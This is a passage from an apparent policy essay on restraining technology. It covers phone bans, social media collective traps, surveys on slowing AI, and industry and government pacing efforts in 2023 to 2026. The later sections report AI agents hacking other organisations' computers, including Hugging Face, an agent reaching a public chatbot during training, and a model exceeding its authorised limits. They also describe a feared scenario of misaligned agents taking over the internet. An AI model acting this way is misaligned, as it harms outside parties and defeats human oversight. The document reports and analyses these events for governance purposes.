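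Studies of other restrictions are somewhat more favourable. Allcott and colleagues cite David Figlio and Umut Özek, who found in 2025 that test scores in a large Florida district rose by about 0.6 percentile points in the second year after schools told students to keep phones silent and out of sight. Recent research found that bans in Norway improved girls' grades and reduced bullying. A ban in Rio de Janeiro raised test scores. Alp Sungu and colleagues found in 2025 that collecting phones in class improved grades at Indian colleges but not students' overall well-being. Some of the schools without pouches in the American study already had milder rules, so the study compares pouches with a mixture of policies, not with unrestricted phone use.

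A school phone ban does not necessarily reduce the total time young people spend on their phones, since they can easily catch up on messages after school. In a 2025 study, the British researcher Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared pupils at 30 English schools. Pupils at schools with strict rules used their phones less during school hours, but over the whole week there was no clear difference in phone use or mental well-being. Because the study compared different schools at one point in time, it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the American study.

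### What the rules restricted and how much people wanted it

| Case | What the rule restricted | Demand | Effect | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAS | State project | Strong from its designers, weak from rival ministries | Never built | None |
| PGP | Copyable software | Strong among a minority | Spread abroad almost at once | Downloads and printed code |
| Browser encryption | Products of identifiable firms | Strong from businesses | Weaker export versions for about five years | Foreign products |
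| Gaming in China | Services of many firms | Strong | No fall in total play, unclear for minors | Adults' accounts, smaller games |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Service of one firm | Strong among some programmers | Blocked for four weeks, then changed terms | VPNs, other AI tools |
| Social media in Australia | Accounts with identifiable firms | Very strong | A fifth fewer children with accounts, little change in use | Kept accounts, use without an account |
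| Facial recognition | Use by public agencies | Moderate, higher when crime rose | Total effect unknown, some bans reversed | Other police forces, private cameras |
| Phones in schools | Device in a supervised place | Very strong | Large fall in use during lessons | Use after school |

Locking phones in pouches at school cut personal use in lessons by about 80 per cent, while the share of Australian children using an age-restricted platform fell by 5 per cent. Demand alone doesn't explain the difference, because teenagers want their phones at school largely for the same apps that Australia restricts. The school rule is easier to enforce. A teacher can see whether a pouch is locked, but a platform has to infer a user's age remotely and loses users if it is strict. The comparison is imperfect because a pupil has to wait only until the end of the day, while an Australian 13-year-old has to wait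 three years.

The American encryption rule is a useful test because it applied to two kinds of supplier, Netscape and Zimmermann, and foreign customers wanted strong encryption from either. Netscape complied because it had an address, revenue and lawyers, but nobody could recall the copies of Zimmermann's PGP. Something similar may have happened in China, where Tencent reported a steep fall in how much minors played its games, while data from smaller developers showed no fall.

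What a rule restricts seems to explain compliance better than demand does, at least while the rule is in force. Demand matters more to how long the rule lasts. American software companies got the export rule relaxed because they were losing sales abroad, and New Orleans gave up its ban when voters were worried about murder. This fits the older cases outside computing, in which restraint tended to fail when the people able to evade it had much to gain. What a rule restricts largely determines who can evade it. This is only a plausible pattern, because there are just eight cases and the categories were drawn after the results were known.

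These restrictions influenced how digital technology is used, but none has clearly reduced total use. Italy's block changed ChatGPT's terms, Australia's rule mostly changed how children reach social media, and school bans moved phone use to later in the day. Governments that want less use overall would need to restrict something that people cannot easily replace or postpone.

A government's ability to restrict an AI model depends partly on how the developer releases it. If people can reach the model only through the developer's servers, it is a service, and a government can order the developer to change or withdraw it, as Italy did. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, it becomes copyable software, and a later ban would face the same problem as restrictions on PGP. Chip export controls and moratoria on data centres apply earlier, to physical equipment, which cannot be copied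 like software.

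## Experiments and surveys on users and the public

Most Australian children under 16 kept using social media after the law restricted their accounts. They may have wanted to, and people often explain the spread of information technology this way. But people may also keep using a technology out of habit, because their friends use it, or because they think nobody can do anything about it. These pressures are forms of cultural inertia, and researchers have measured some of them.

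### Leaving alone and leaving together

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of American college students on what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them. The main samples, surveyed in the summer of 2023, included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

Through a series of choices, each student first revealed the lowest payment for which she would deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A computer would then draw an offer. If it exceeded her price and she was chosen for the study, she would receive the whole offer, so she could not gain by exaggerating. The economists next found what her price would be if the other participating students at her university had also received offers to leave. Finally, they asked whether she would prefer to have all the participants' accounts deactivated, including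 her own, and how much she would pay for that or require in return.

| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the others stay | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| She leaves after the others have received offers to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone leaves, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would be better off if everyone left | 60% | 46% |

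Press accounts often give slightly different figures. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, quotes $59 and $28 for TikTok, which match the first version of the study.

The average user would demand $55 to give up TikTok alone, but would pay $24 to have it gone from the whole campus. These answers are consistent because they compare different situations. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to her. She would pay $24 to move from the present situation to that one, so the present is worth −$24. If she left alone, she would need $55 to be as well off as she is now, so being without TikTok while everyone else has it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. If the others had left, she would need $39 to leave too, so keeping TikTok would then be worth $39.

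| The average TikTok user | Others use TikTok | Others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| Does not use it | −$79 | $0 |

She is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, by $55 if they use it and by $39 if they don't. But she would rather nobody used it than everybody did. This is a collective trap, with the same structure as the two-developer game without danger, in which each developer races although both would prefer that neither did.

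A promise among the students to leave together would therefore probably fail, because each would want to return once the others had left. Bursztyn and colleagues make the same point, but note that the $39 may partly reflect the rest of the world still being on TikTok. In Arthur's model of adoption, by contrast, people who had all moved to the better technology would have no reason to go back.

These results are consistent with premise 2 of the momentum argument, since each student gains by using the platform. But they undermine the inference from "people keep using it" to "people want it". Economists usually assume that if people choose a product, its existence makes them better off. This holds only if other people's use of the product doesn't make non-users worse off. Non-users of TikTok would pay $65 on average for its users to leave, so evidently it does make them worse off.

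Not every user is caught in the trap. About 40 per cent of TikTok users and more than half of Instagram users would not have been better off if everyone had left, and the median Instagram user would have had to be paid $10 to accept everyone leaving. A ban would help some users and harm others.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. Users of these apps wanted them to exist, and would have needed a substantial payment to accept everyone losing them. When asked why they still used a platform they would rather see disappear, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out, but also entertainment, information and addiction.

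A company can raise demand in such a market by making life worse for people who stay out. Apple's messaging service shows texts from other makers' phones in green bubbles, which some American teenagers find embarrassing. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recommend regulating features that mainly penalise non-users. Such a rule would steer the technology without requiring anyone to stop using it.

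The experiment has several weaknesses. No campus-wide deactivation took place, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up. Students in the Instagram experiment thought it had about a 45 per cent chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely were keener on having everyone leave. All the surveys took place during the summer holidays, when students couldn't meet in person as easily and may have valued the platforms more.

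Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. Weighted by group size, that is about 47 per cent of all Instagram users in the survey. The trap therefore seems to be common among American students, but the dollar amounts are much less reliable.

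The first version of the study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), also reports a survey about the pace of new products. Even among American iPhone owners, 91 per cent preferred a world in which Apple released a new model every other year rather than every year. But they gave up nothing by answering this way, and fewer releases need not mean slower progress.

### Habit and self-control

Even people with perfect self-control can be caught in a collective trap. Others may use their phones more than they want to, regardless of what their friends do. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this overuse among about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

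They offered some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group. In the three weeks after that, they used them 12 minutes a day less, about a fifth of the original reduction. Habit usually favours technologies that people already use, but here it also helped to preserve a reduction.

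Other participants could set daily limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day and which they mostly could not override immediately. They had no financial reason to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones that restricted them. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep this function for three weeks.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use the apps 31 per cent less if they had no self-control problems. The estimate depends on a model of how habits build up and fade. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the covid-19 pandemic, when people spent more time on screens. The model also leaves out how one person's use affects another's, so if people use social media more when their friends do, self-control problems could account for a larger share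 of use.

Even if the estimate is right, over two-thirds of the use would remain. Phone owners can also deal with this part of cultural inertia individually, with a tool that a phone maker could provide to everybody. They can't escape a collective trap that way, because a limit on one student's phone doesn't limit her classmates' phones.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

People who misjudge what a platform does for them might find they are happier without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The main sample had about 1,700 people. Those who left gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They also reported slightly greater well-being (0.09 standard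 deviations). Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app about a fifth less than the control group, and they asked for less money to give it up again.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger trial, which recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. About a quarter of them could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off it for one. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

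People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. That is enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the many outcomes tested. For comparison, psychological treatments improve emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

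In the later trial, people who left Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of theirs on them. This agrees with evidence from school phone bans that people tend to move their use elsewhere. It also suggests that giving up one platform is a poor measure of what giving up social media altogether would be like.

These trials seem to contradict the students' answers, which imply that a student who quit TikTok while others stayed would be $55 worse off. People who quit Facebook while others stayed felt slightly better. People may value things other than their mood, such as news of events and contact with relatives. They may also overestimate what they will miss, which would explain why Facebook users asked for less money after four weeks without it. The samples also differ, since everyone in the 2020 trial had agreed to leave for $25 a week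 and so probably valued Facebook less than most users do.

In both trials, the participants' friends stayed on the platform. Nobody has run an experiment of this size in which a whole community leaves at once, so the students' stated preference for leaving together remains untested.

### What people say about slowing AI

Surveys about AI policy, like the question about everyone leaving TikTok, ask people to choose for society. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked roughly 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities. The government could keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or it could develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

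In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent of Americans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. Among AI experts, 56 per cent worried more that it would not go far enough. In a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025, 70 per cent thought AI regulation was necessary. In Britain, a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans.

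In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it was proved safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured the present course of fast development with little regulation.

The majorities are large, but they depend on the options respondents were given. The 64 per cent includes both people who want a permanent halt and people who would accept superhuman AI after a convincing safety test. A developer who expected to pass such a test next year could agree with the statement. Agreeing that "regulation is necessary" commits a respondent to even less, since regulation could mean a ban on training larger models or a label on artificial images. In neither case were respondents asked what they would give up,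 whereas the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok had to consider paying for it.

Most of the questions also don't mention other countries. In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many of them must also have put safety rules ahead of speed. A president could cite the survey to justify either slowing AI or refusing to slow it because of China.

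Wording also affects the results. In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against in the same month. The wording and the choice of sample may have changed the size of the majority by several points, but supporters outnumbered opponents each time.

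A more serious weakness is that people can hold such opinions without caring much about them. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 72 per cent said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. A legislator takes little risk by siding with companies that strongly oppose a law if most of the voters who favour it don't care much about it. Priorities can change quickly, though, and this survey dates from a few months after ChatGPT's release.

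AI researchers are more divided. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked the researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that a change of speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
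|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| The current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The assumption about all projects removes the fear of falling behind a rival. Even so, slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than slower. That fear therefore could not have been their only reason, although they may have had careers or investments that depended on faster progress. But 35 per cent of the people best placed to speed up the technology would have liked the whole field to go more slowly, which nobody could infer from their continued work in it.

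### Inevitability in the United States Senate

A legislator who hears that voters want slower AI may still think slowing it is impossible. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, sorting passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Technology industry representatives were the largest group of witnesses.

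One of the three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' proposal to pause development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both called for the pause, testified at the same hearing.

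Leach points out that the industry's position was inconsistent. Its witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also warned that anything beyond light regulation could hold back innovation. Both claims could be true if a law slowed AI in the United States and the work moved abroad. But that is an argument about foreign competition, and saying that the genie has left the bottle doesn't support it. Dally's point about copying also applies only to existing software, not to the next frontier model.

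The study shows that senators and witnesses assumed AI was inevitable and used this as a reason not to slow it. It does not count how often they did so, and a single reader chose the themes. Leach goes further and argues that this belief led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. Yet in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent regulator. Blumenthal seems to have thought a pause was hopeless but licensing was possible, so his belief in inevitability discouraged one kind of restraint more than others.

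His gold-rush comparison also gives a reason for his pessimism. Prospectors keep digging because others are digging and nobody enforces any rules. A senator could in principle provide that enforcement, and Blumenthal tried to do so with his proposal.

### Does belief in inevitability fulfil itself?

If enough people think that restraint is impossible, they may not attempt it, and the technology will then arrive as they expected. For this to happen, the belief must make people try less, and the lost effort must have been enough to change the outcome. Evidence for the first step is much easier to find than evidence for the second.

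When legislators call a pause impossible and do not propose one, their belief may have stopped them, as the theory holds, or they may have correctly judged that they lacked the votes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell a random half of a group that AI development is unstoppable and the other half that governments have slowed comparable technologies, then count how many in each half write to their representative or give money to a campaign. To test the theory's second step, researchers would need to compare similar countries or industries that differed in this belief before anyone knew how hard restraint would be.

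In theory, the effect of believing that something is inevitable depends on people's situation. In the two-developer game with danger, the developers will race if both believe that the race is inevitable, but they can avoid it if each expects the other to hold back. The average TikTok user, by contrast, is better off with an account whatever she expects her classmates to do, so the belief that they will stay cannot be what keeps her there.

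The Manhattan Project is a partial historical example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany was interested in uranium. Technology and Society describes how the letter led to the project, which set out to build the bomb before Germany could, although Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The fear of a German bomb thus helped to start a race to build one. But the Americans feared a particular enemy, which is different from believing that the bomb was inevitable, and we cannot tell from this case whether somebody would have built it a few years later anyway.

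There is better evidence that people adjust their opinions to whatever seems settled. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin found that San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the days after it took effect than in the days before, and that people in Ontario responded similarly to new limits on smoking. The same tendency could lead people to accept an AI system once it is in general use. But both of these changes were restrictions, so a law that slowed AI might also gain support once it was in force.

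## Attempts to slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Senator Blumenthal said in 2023 that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, and none did that year. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each temporarily stopped some of their own training, and the heads of both companies were asking for limits that would apply to everyone. These attempts did not halt the technology. Whether they slowed it depends on whether progress is measured by a single company's next model or by the best model anyone has built.

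### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pledge

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it, as did tens of thousands of others later. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

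No major laboratory announced that it would comply with the letter. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter. Several companies were training competitors to GPT-4, but for most of a year no rival released a clearly better model, so the lack of releases could have been mistaken for a pause.

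Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the idea of a pause "made little sense back then". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that laboratories would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment (whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but a pause could also have given legislators time to prepare, regardless of how capable the models were.

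In September 2023, Anthropic made a narrower promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. Anthropic announced no pause under the policy and rewrote it in February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

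That condition makes premise 4 company policy, because in a close race some rival is always near enough to excuse the company from stopping. Yet nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run, even though by its own account its American rivals were only a few months away. Withdrawing the pledge evidently didn't end the company's restraint, but it left outsiders with fewer commitments to hold the company to.

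### Chips and data centres

The United States government has limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022, longer than any laboratory's pause has lasted. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, then loosened them in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The rules do not limit training by American companies.

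Chinese companies continued with older, smuggled and domestic chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the export controls. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The controls may account for some of this lead, but nobody knows how Chinese laboratories would have done with all the chips they wanted.

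Slowing Chinese competitors can make it less risky for the American companies that lead the field to slow down, although it does not directly slow the frontier. Amodei supports controls partly for this reason. NDTV Profit reports that he wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling and unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass for this purpose.

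The same controls may make an agreement with China harder to reach, because a government has little reason to join a slowdown it thinks is meant to keep it behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

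Local opposition, usually over electricity, water, noise or land, has also delayed some of the data centres used for AI. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres. The main effect of a local ban can be to move construction elsewhere. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers built many across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Meanwhile, the largest technology companies' total spending kept rising.

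### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* gave the later proposals their name, but like the 2023 letter, it was not binding. The companies had more pressing reasons to stop. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, most notably those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

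After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused training them on riskier tasks. Other work continued. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and OpenAI began releasing its flagship GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the hold on that run ended.

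Later in September, OpenAI made a broader pause, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

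Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, so its September pause had either ended by then or allowed new releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted and openly hostile article.

OpenAI and Anthropic were able to stop this work at short notice, without a treaty or a law, but they were responding to failures of their own systems. A company whose agents attack strangers' computers risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so stopping may have been in their own interest. Under Premise 2, each further step benefits whoever takes it, but for a few weeks this may have been untrue of some training runs. Anthropic claims that it also stopped in November, when nothing had just gone wrong, which is harder to explain.

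### Amodei's September essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei also feared that in six to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

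He hoped to gain a year or two before models became dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Under pacing, as he defined it, companies could keep training models but would take the time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, since the other steps need others' consent. Competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down, so he suggested governments grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

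NDTV Profit describes how the limits might work. A model that reached a certain level of capability would have to pass a checkpoint, where its developer would present evidence that it was safe enough to develop further or release. Amodei also considered limiting training compute or the use of AI to improve AI, but thought companies could evade such limits more easily than tests of a model's behaviour. He expected governments to agree on banning uses such as designing biological weapons sooner than on a general slowdown.

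Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also supported Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back capabilities is a different policy from slowing research. A company that keeps its best model for its own researchers gives up sales, but may develop its next model just as soon.

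The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should set standards voluntarily rather than wait for legislation, and that permanent evaluators would make those standards easier to verify. Fudenberg and Koh suggested outside evaluators for much the same reason.

### Anthropic's delay and the five principles

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend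 it if necessary.

Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's admission that they would make up for some of the delay, but not all of it. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. A six-week delay would be nearly half of a three-month gap between American companies, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over China.

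Anthropic also began a smaller experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use the model to make later models more capable. They may still use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait longer. It is one of the five principles for legislation that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes. Mynavi News gives the details:

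| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers examine models, and authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's |
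| Waiting period | Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait |
| Pacing | Authorities can block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security do not match their capabilities |

The waiting period resembles the lag on research models in Gan's comparison of rules, and how much it delays research depends on how much better the new model is at research. If researchers work 20 per cent faster with the new model than with the old one, a 14-day wait sets them back just over two days, because the work they do in that time would have taken 11.7 days with the new model. A 90-day wait would set them back 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the same waits would set them back 7 and 45 days.

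The rule would therefore slow a laboratory most when its models were improving its research fastest. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control. At present the rule would probably slow research only a little, but it would give people time to examine a new model before that model helped to design the next one. Inspectors would have to check which models the researchers were using, including any that developers hid or did not classify as frontier models.

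The pacing principle could delay a model for much longer, because it sets no date on which the developer may proceed. It also depends on authorities being able to tell whether a model is safe enough. Mowshowitz, who supports the principles, worries that companies could comply with the rules on risk reports and testing without becoming much safer.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first supports the momentum argument. The other two are reasons to want the technology, and they would apply even if everyone could stop together. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's answer would show whether he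 objects to a pause because he thinks it is infeasible or because he thinks it is undesirable.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that this would preserve individual freedom and human control, and that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it became too capable for them to understand. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

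OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this on 22 November. OpenAI records the logarithm of perplexity on text that it kept out of the training data:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the sample, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower L means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports what OpenAI observed at various values of L. The middle column converts each value into an average probability for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

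| L | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, in GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning, in GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet reached, new capabilities expected |

Pachocki says that nobody could have been sure beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity values, so regulators would have to guess where to put a limit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports other problems with the measure. Developers test their models on different data. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models by other methods. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't check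 them.

Even so, perplexity may be a better basis for limits than compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute. A fixed limit on compute would allow increasingly capable models as efficiency improved.

Both companies would hold a model back until its developer could show it was safe enough. They differ more over who would enforce this. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI proposes shared industry standards and, according to InfoCom, leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. If it kept to this and monitoring never improved enough, it would have to stop at the last safe level, though Altman and Brockman say they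 want to keep building more capable AI.

### The governments' answers

Trump rejected a slowdown. He replied to Amodei's September essay that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto, and said later that month that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development. Gan's model suggests that the accord could increase that speed.

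After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin regular talks on AI. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help each government learn about the other's accidents, but it doesn't commit either to slowing AI development. Amodei also expects authoritarian governments to cheat on a slowdown if they can do so undetected.

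California has required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. Neither law sets a pace for development. In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing for the most serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared lawmakers to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. In November he was still presenting an outline of a law for Congress to consider.

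He wants any federal law to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they obeyed the law. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to change, so Trump's refusal may not settle the matter for long.

### Did the frontier slow?

| Attempt | What stopped and for how long | What continued |
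|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | No training that any company announced | Training of competitors to GPT-4 |
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023–2026 | No training that it announced | Its own training and its rivals' |
| Chip export controls | Sales of many advanced chips to China since 2022, with exceptions | American training, and Chinese training on other chips |
| Data-centre moratoria | Construction in certain places, for months or years | Construction elsewhere |
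| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, the largest run until 28 August | Preparation of GPT-6 Astra, releases by rivals |
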